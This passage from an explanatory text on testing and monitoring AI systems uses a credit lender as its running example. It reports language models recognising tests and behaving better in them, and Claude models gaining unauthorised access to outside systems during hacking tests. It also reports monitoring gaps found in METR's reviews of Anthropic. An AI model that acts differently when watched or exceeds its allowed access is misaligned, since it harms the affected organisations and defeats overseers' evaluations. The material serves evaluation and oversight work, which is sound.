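| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Faults that somebody thought to test for | Rare failures and situations nobody imagined |
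| Trials with users | Confusing screens, advice that people accept too readily | Habits that take months to form |
| Outside audits | Faults the developer overlooked or would rather not report | Anything the auditor cannot see |
| Monitoring in use | Changes in the applicants, the scores or the staff's behaviour | Harm that leaves no trace in the records |
| Incident reports | Serious failures, including kinds nobody predicted | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

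Tests before release are the easiest to repeat, because the lender can run thousands of invented applications through a new model overnight. Trials with users take longer and often need more people than a lender has. Suppose 80% of loan officers catch a planted error on the old screen, and the lender hopes a new screen will raise this to 90%. The lender would need about 200 officers on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 officers, it could detect only very large effects and obvious misunderstandings.

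### Noticing change before anyone has defaulted

The method of comparing explanations that Mougan Navarro proposes can warn the lender of a change long before anyone defaults. It works at the moment when a model has scored new cases but nobody has acted on the scores. The lender could apply it like this:

1. Take past applications that the model did not train on, and calculate how many points each feature contributed to each score.
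2. Do the same for this week's applicants, before any letters go out.
3. Put both sets in one table and train a second program to guess, from the contributions alone, whether a row is old or new.
4. Try the second program on rows it has not seen and calculate its AUC, here the chance that it ranks a random new row as more likely to be new than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, find out which features gave the new rows away and ask a person to investigate.

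For example, suppose every past applicant had been in their job for at least a year, while 40% of this week's applicants have only just started, and nothing else has changed. The second program can identify those 40% because years in the job contributed 0 points to their scores, but it does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the lender knows within a week that its applicants have changed.

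If the lender compared the applicants' recorded figures directly, it would also get alarms about changes in facts that the model ignores, such as which phone companies applicants use. Mougan Navarro found that comparing contributions is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than methods that look only at the data. If the lender checks every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it should still expect two or three false alarms a year.

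The same test can compare two groups of people instead of two periods. If the second program cannot predict from the contributions which group an applicant belongs to, the model meets a condition that Mougan Navarro calls equal treatment. This standard is strict, because the lender's formula would fail it whenever one group earns more than the other, even though the formula applies the same three weights to everybody.

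The lender still needs repayment outcomes to notice that missed payments have become weaker evidence about repayment. It can get early outcomes by recording who pays the first instalment late. To learn about applicants it would normally refuse, it could approve a random share of them and see who repays. Some of these loans would lose the lender money and hurt borrowers who cannot repay, so the share and the amounts should be small.

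### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the lender adds a chat assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions, and wants to be sure that it never advises anyone to skip the rent. It runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no such advice. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

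If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, the lender would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so it can treat 0.1% as an upper bound at the 95% confidence level. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials when none of them fail, so the lender would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring it down to one in a million.

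The bound is looser than it looks in several common situations. If the lender wrote 100 questions and asked each one 30 times, and the assistant gives much the same answer every time, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than to 3,000, and the bound is about 3%. If an automatic judge spots only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The bound is also much looser for small groups than for customers overall. If 8 in 1,000 customers are seasonal workers, only about 24 of the test conversations concern them, and the bound for this group is nearly 12%.

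The trials must also resemble real use. Customers may write in dialect, paste in half a contract, or mention the rent only after twenty messages about something else. The lender can base its trials on the patterns of real conversations. With current language models, though, even realistic questions may not be enough.

### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can also behave differently in tests, even if nobody programmed it to. It can recognise a test because its training data include descriptions of how researchers test models, and because invented dilemmas often have telltale signs, such as a conveniently placed secret or a company with a generic name.

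Developers look for remarks such as "this is probably a test" in a model's written reasoning and report what they find in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Such findings are hard to compare between developers because they depend on the tests used and on which remarks are counted. Counting remarks also misses any case where the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

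Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 99% of tests and gives none in those. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.01%, so the lender has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials. If it saw none, the lender would report an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more trials of the same kind would give a more precise estimate only of how the assistant behaves in tests.

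When a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence that the model will behave well in real use. Misbehaviour in a test is still good evidence of a fault, whether or not the model recognised the test. The lender's three-feature formula does not have this problem, because it gives the same score to the same three figures in a test and in real use.

To account for models recognising tests, developers can build tests from real conversations and files, or search the model's reasoning for signs of recognition and analyse those cases separately. They can also change the model's internal activity. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it weakened the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is a warning that tests may understate misbehaviour, although changing a model's internal activity may also alter other behaviour.

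Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

### METR's review of a claim of low risk

A review from October 2026 shows how this uncertainty affects an actual judgment. In August, Anthropic had published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its most capable models as of mid-July, including one that it used only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its previous rating had been "very low".

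Anthropic based the rating on eight claims. The most important ones were that:

- the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities
- the faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to do much harm
- a severe fault that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely
- safeguards such as monitoring and restricted computing environments would probably prevent catastrophe from the less pervasive faults

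It was less confident about its safeguards against a pervasive fault it had missed, and considered them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supported the third claim with four arguments, each of which it considered enough to make such a fault "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments drew on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one only if they do not share a weakness. If the earlier models also recognised tests, Anthropic's good experience with them is weaker evidence too. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

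METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

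Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

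An argument from limited capability resembles the lender's cap of 5,000 euros. If a system cannot do serious damage, nobody has to find out whether it would. Capability is also easier to test than intention, provided that the model does not hide what it can do. But the lender's cap is fixed, while new models become more capable. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The argument therefore needs checking again with every new model, and it will eventually fail.

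Earlier in the year, METR had relied on another kind of evidence, a model's record in public use. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but worried that the model's recognition of tests had weakened Anthropic's results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This reasoning is sensible, and public use provides far more trials than any laboratory could run. But such evidence is not available before a model is released, and relying on it assumes that people notice incidents.

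### Incidents that nobody had noticed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were in tests of their hacking skills, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was real. A model that treats everything as a test can therefore also do real damage.

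Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's remark about weeks of public use without major incidents was still accurate, because this incident happened in testing. But it had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and was found partly because an outside organisation was going to look at the records.

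Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

This search is far more thorough than most companies could attempt, but it depends on the first scan. If someone checked that scan by reading 3,000 random transcripts from the 472 million it did not flag, and found nothing wrong, the arithmetic above shows that as many as 470,000 of the unflagged transcripts could still contain a problem. Random checks work well for estimating how often common faults occur, but they are nearly useless for finding four cases in half a billion. To find faults that rare, investigators need a filter aimed at the specific fault, so they have to know roughly what they are looking for.

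Monitoring programs can also fail without anyone noticing. The commentary on the August report mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. The lender could guard against this by planting a known fault in its records every month and checking that the monitoring program raises an alert.

### What outside evaluators can see

METR carried out three reviews of Anthropic's models or reports in the autumn of 2026, on very different terms:

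| Published | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | To review and edit it |
| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | To veto or redact it |
| November, on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks inside the company, about fifteen interviews, and internal data | To redact non-public information |

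For the September evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied and ran only a few tests of its own. Evaluators in that position can spot a weak argument or an odd result, but would have trouble detecting something the company overlooked or left out.

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like its own employees have. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and says they must be expert and independent, which means holding no Anthropic shares. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR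 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's staff on the November assessment, equal to about two and a half full-time people, took no payment from Anthropic. They could publish their main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

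The fuller access seems to have sharpened METR's judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same eleven weeks, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose reasons stay private, and she thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" when companies make so few claims that an outsider could verify. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, in a TechCrunch quote repeated by EconoTimes, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Both are right that six people with good access cannot replace published methods. But some information is dangerous or commercially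 sensitive, and an evaluator who is allowed to say "we saw the evidence and disagree" is considerably better than a company assessing itself.

METR has also compared companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week pilot METR ran on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Comparing companies' answers to the same questions makes it easier to judge how much each one conceals.

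### Losing a value after launch

The systems discussed so far stay the same while people observe them, but some systems keep learning in use. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel (2023) says that a system disembodies a value if it originally embodied the value but adapts itself so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances.

Suppose the lender designs its assistant to tell every refused applicant that they can ask for a loan officer. The assistant keeps learning from customers' ratings, and customers prefer short replies. In January it tells all refused applicants about the loan officer, but by March it tells only 60% of them, although nobody at the lender decided to drop the information. An inspector who approved the design in January would have been right at the time, but that approval would not show how the assistant behaves in March.

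More careful design would prevent some of these losses but not all. Van de Poel points out that designers cannot foresee some consequences with the knowledge available. Others are not yet determined when the design is finished, because they depend on what people and the system do later. He rejects building moral reasoning into the system so that it can supervise itself, since a more complex system may well have more unintended consequences. Instead, he wants people to monitor how a system changes, understand why, and be able to reverse the change, for example by returning to a stored version.

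Monitoring is thus the first step of a loop. The lender compares the system's behaviour with what was intended, then chooses among the repairs described in the first section, which are to change how people use the system, change its design, or revise its goals. The lender can restore January's assistant within minutes, but it also has to stop rewarding short replies, or the problem will recur by May. Restoring the assistant won't help the applicants who never heard about the loan officer, so the lender should write to them.

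Many language models do not learn while in use. Their developers replace them with new versions, and a value can also disappear between versions, as the falling scores of Claude models on social boundaries showed. This is not disembodying by van de Poel's definition, because the system did not adapt itself, but the remedy is still to repeat the old tests on every new version.

Developers can also be too slow to fix the faults they observe. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes that Anthropic made in the month after it disclosed the hacking incidents. The company attributed the incidents to lax operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, but its repairs had not been enough to prevent the incidents.

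European law will make part of this loop compulsory. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must:

- collect and analyse data on the system's performance, actively and systematically, for as long as the system is in service
- use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements
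- examine how it interacts with other AI systems, where that is relevant
- follow a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation

This will matter in practice for credit scoring from December 2027. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them.

Article 72 does not specify how many failures are too many. It also makes the provider responsible for monitoring, and the provider is often a software company that has no contact with the borrowers. If the lender buys its model from such a company, the company can see the scores but not who repaid or complained, unless the lender tells it. A sensible purchase contract would require both of them to share what they know.

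### Designing a system so that others can observe it

Investigators can search only the records that the designers arranged to keep. For each application, the lender's log should contain the figures that the program received, the version of the model, the score, the threshold, the letter, and anything the loan officer changed. If officers record their own view before they see the score, the log should keep that too, because it is the only way to tell afterwards whether they judged for themselves. The lender can add appeals and repayments later. The log should also record what the system was able to do. Anthropic's first search might have been complete if every transcript had reliably noted whether the internet connection was live.

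The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is long enough to investigate most complaints, but too short for a lender that wants to compare scores with the outcomes of three-year loans. But a log of people's debts also puts those people at risk. The lender could replace names with codes after a year, store the key to the codes separately, and let auditors request it only when they need to trace a case.

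By storing the old model and the old figures, the lender can reproduce a decision that somebody disputes two years later, honour advice it gave under an earlier formula, and return to a version that worked. It needs to store the threshold and the definitions of the features along with the weights, because an old model that receives "years in present job" under a new definition will give different scores.

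An inspector can check most of this before launch by submitting a test application, finding it in the log and rerunning it on last year's model. The terms of an audit are also a design choice, and the lender should settle them before it has anything to hide. Auditors need to draw their own sample of cases, run their own inputs through the model in use, and speak to staff without a manager present. They also need a contract that lets them publish an unfavourable conclusion. The contract can let the lender remove names from the report to protect customers, but not remove findings to protect itself.
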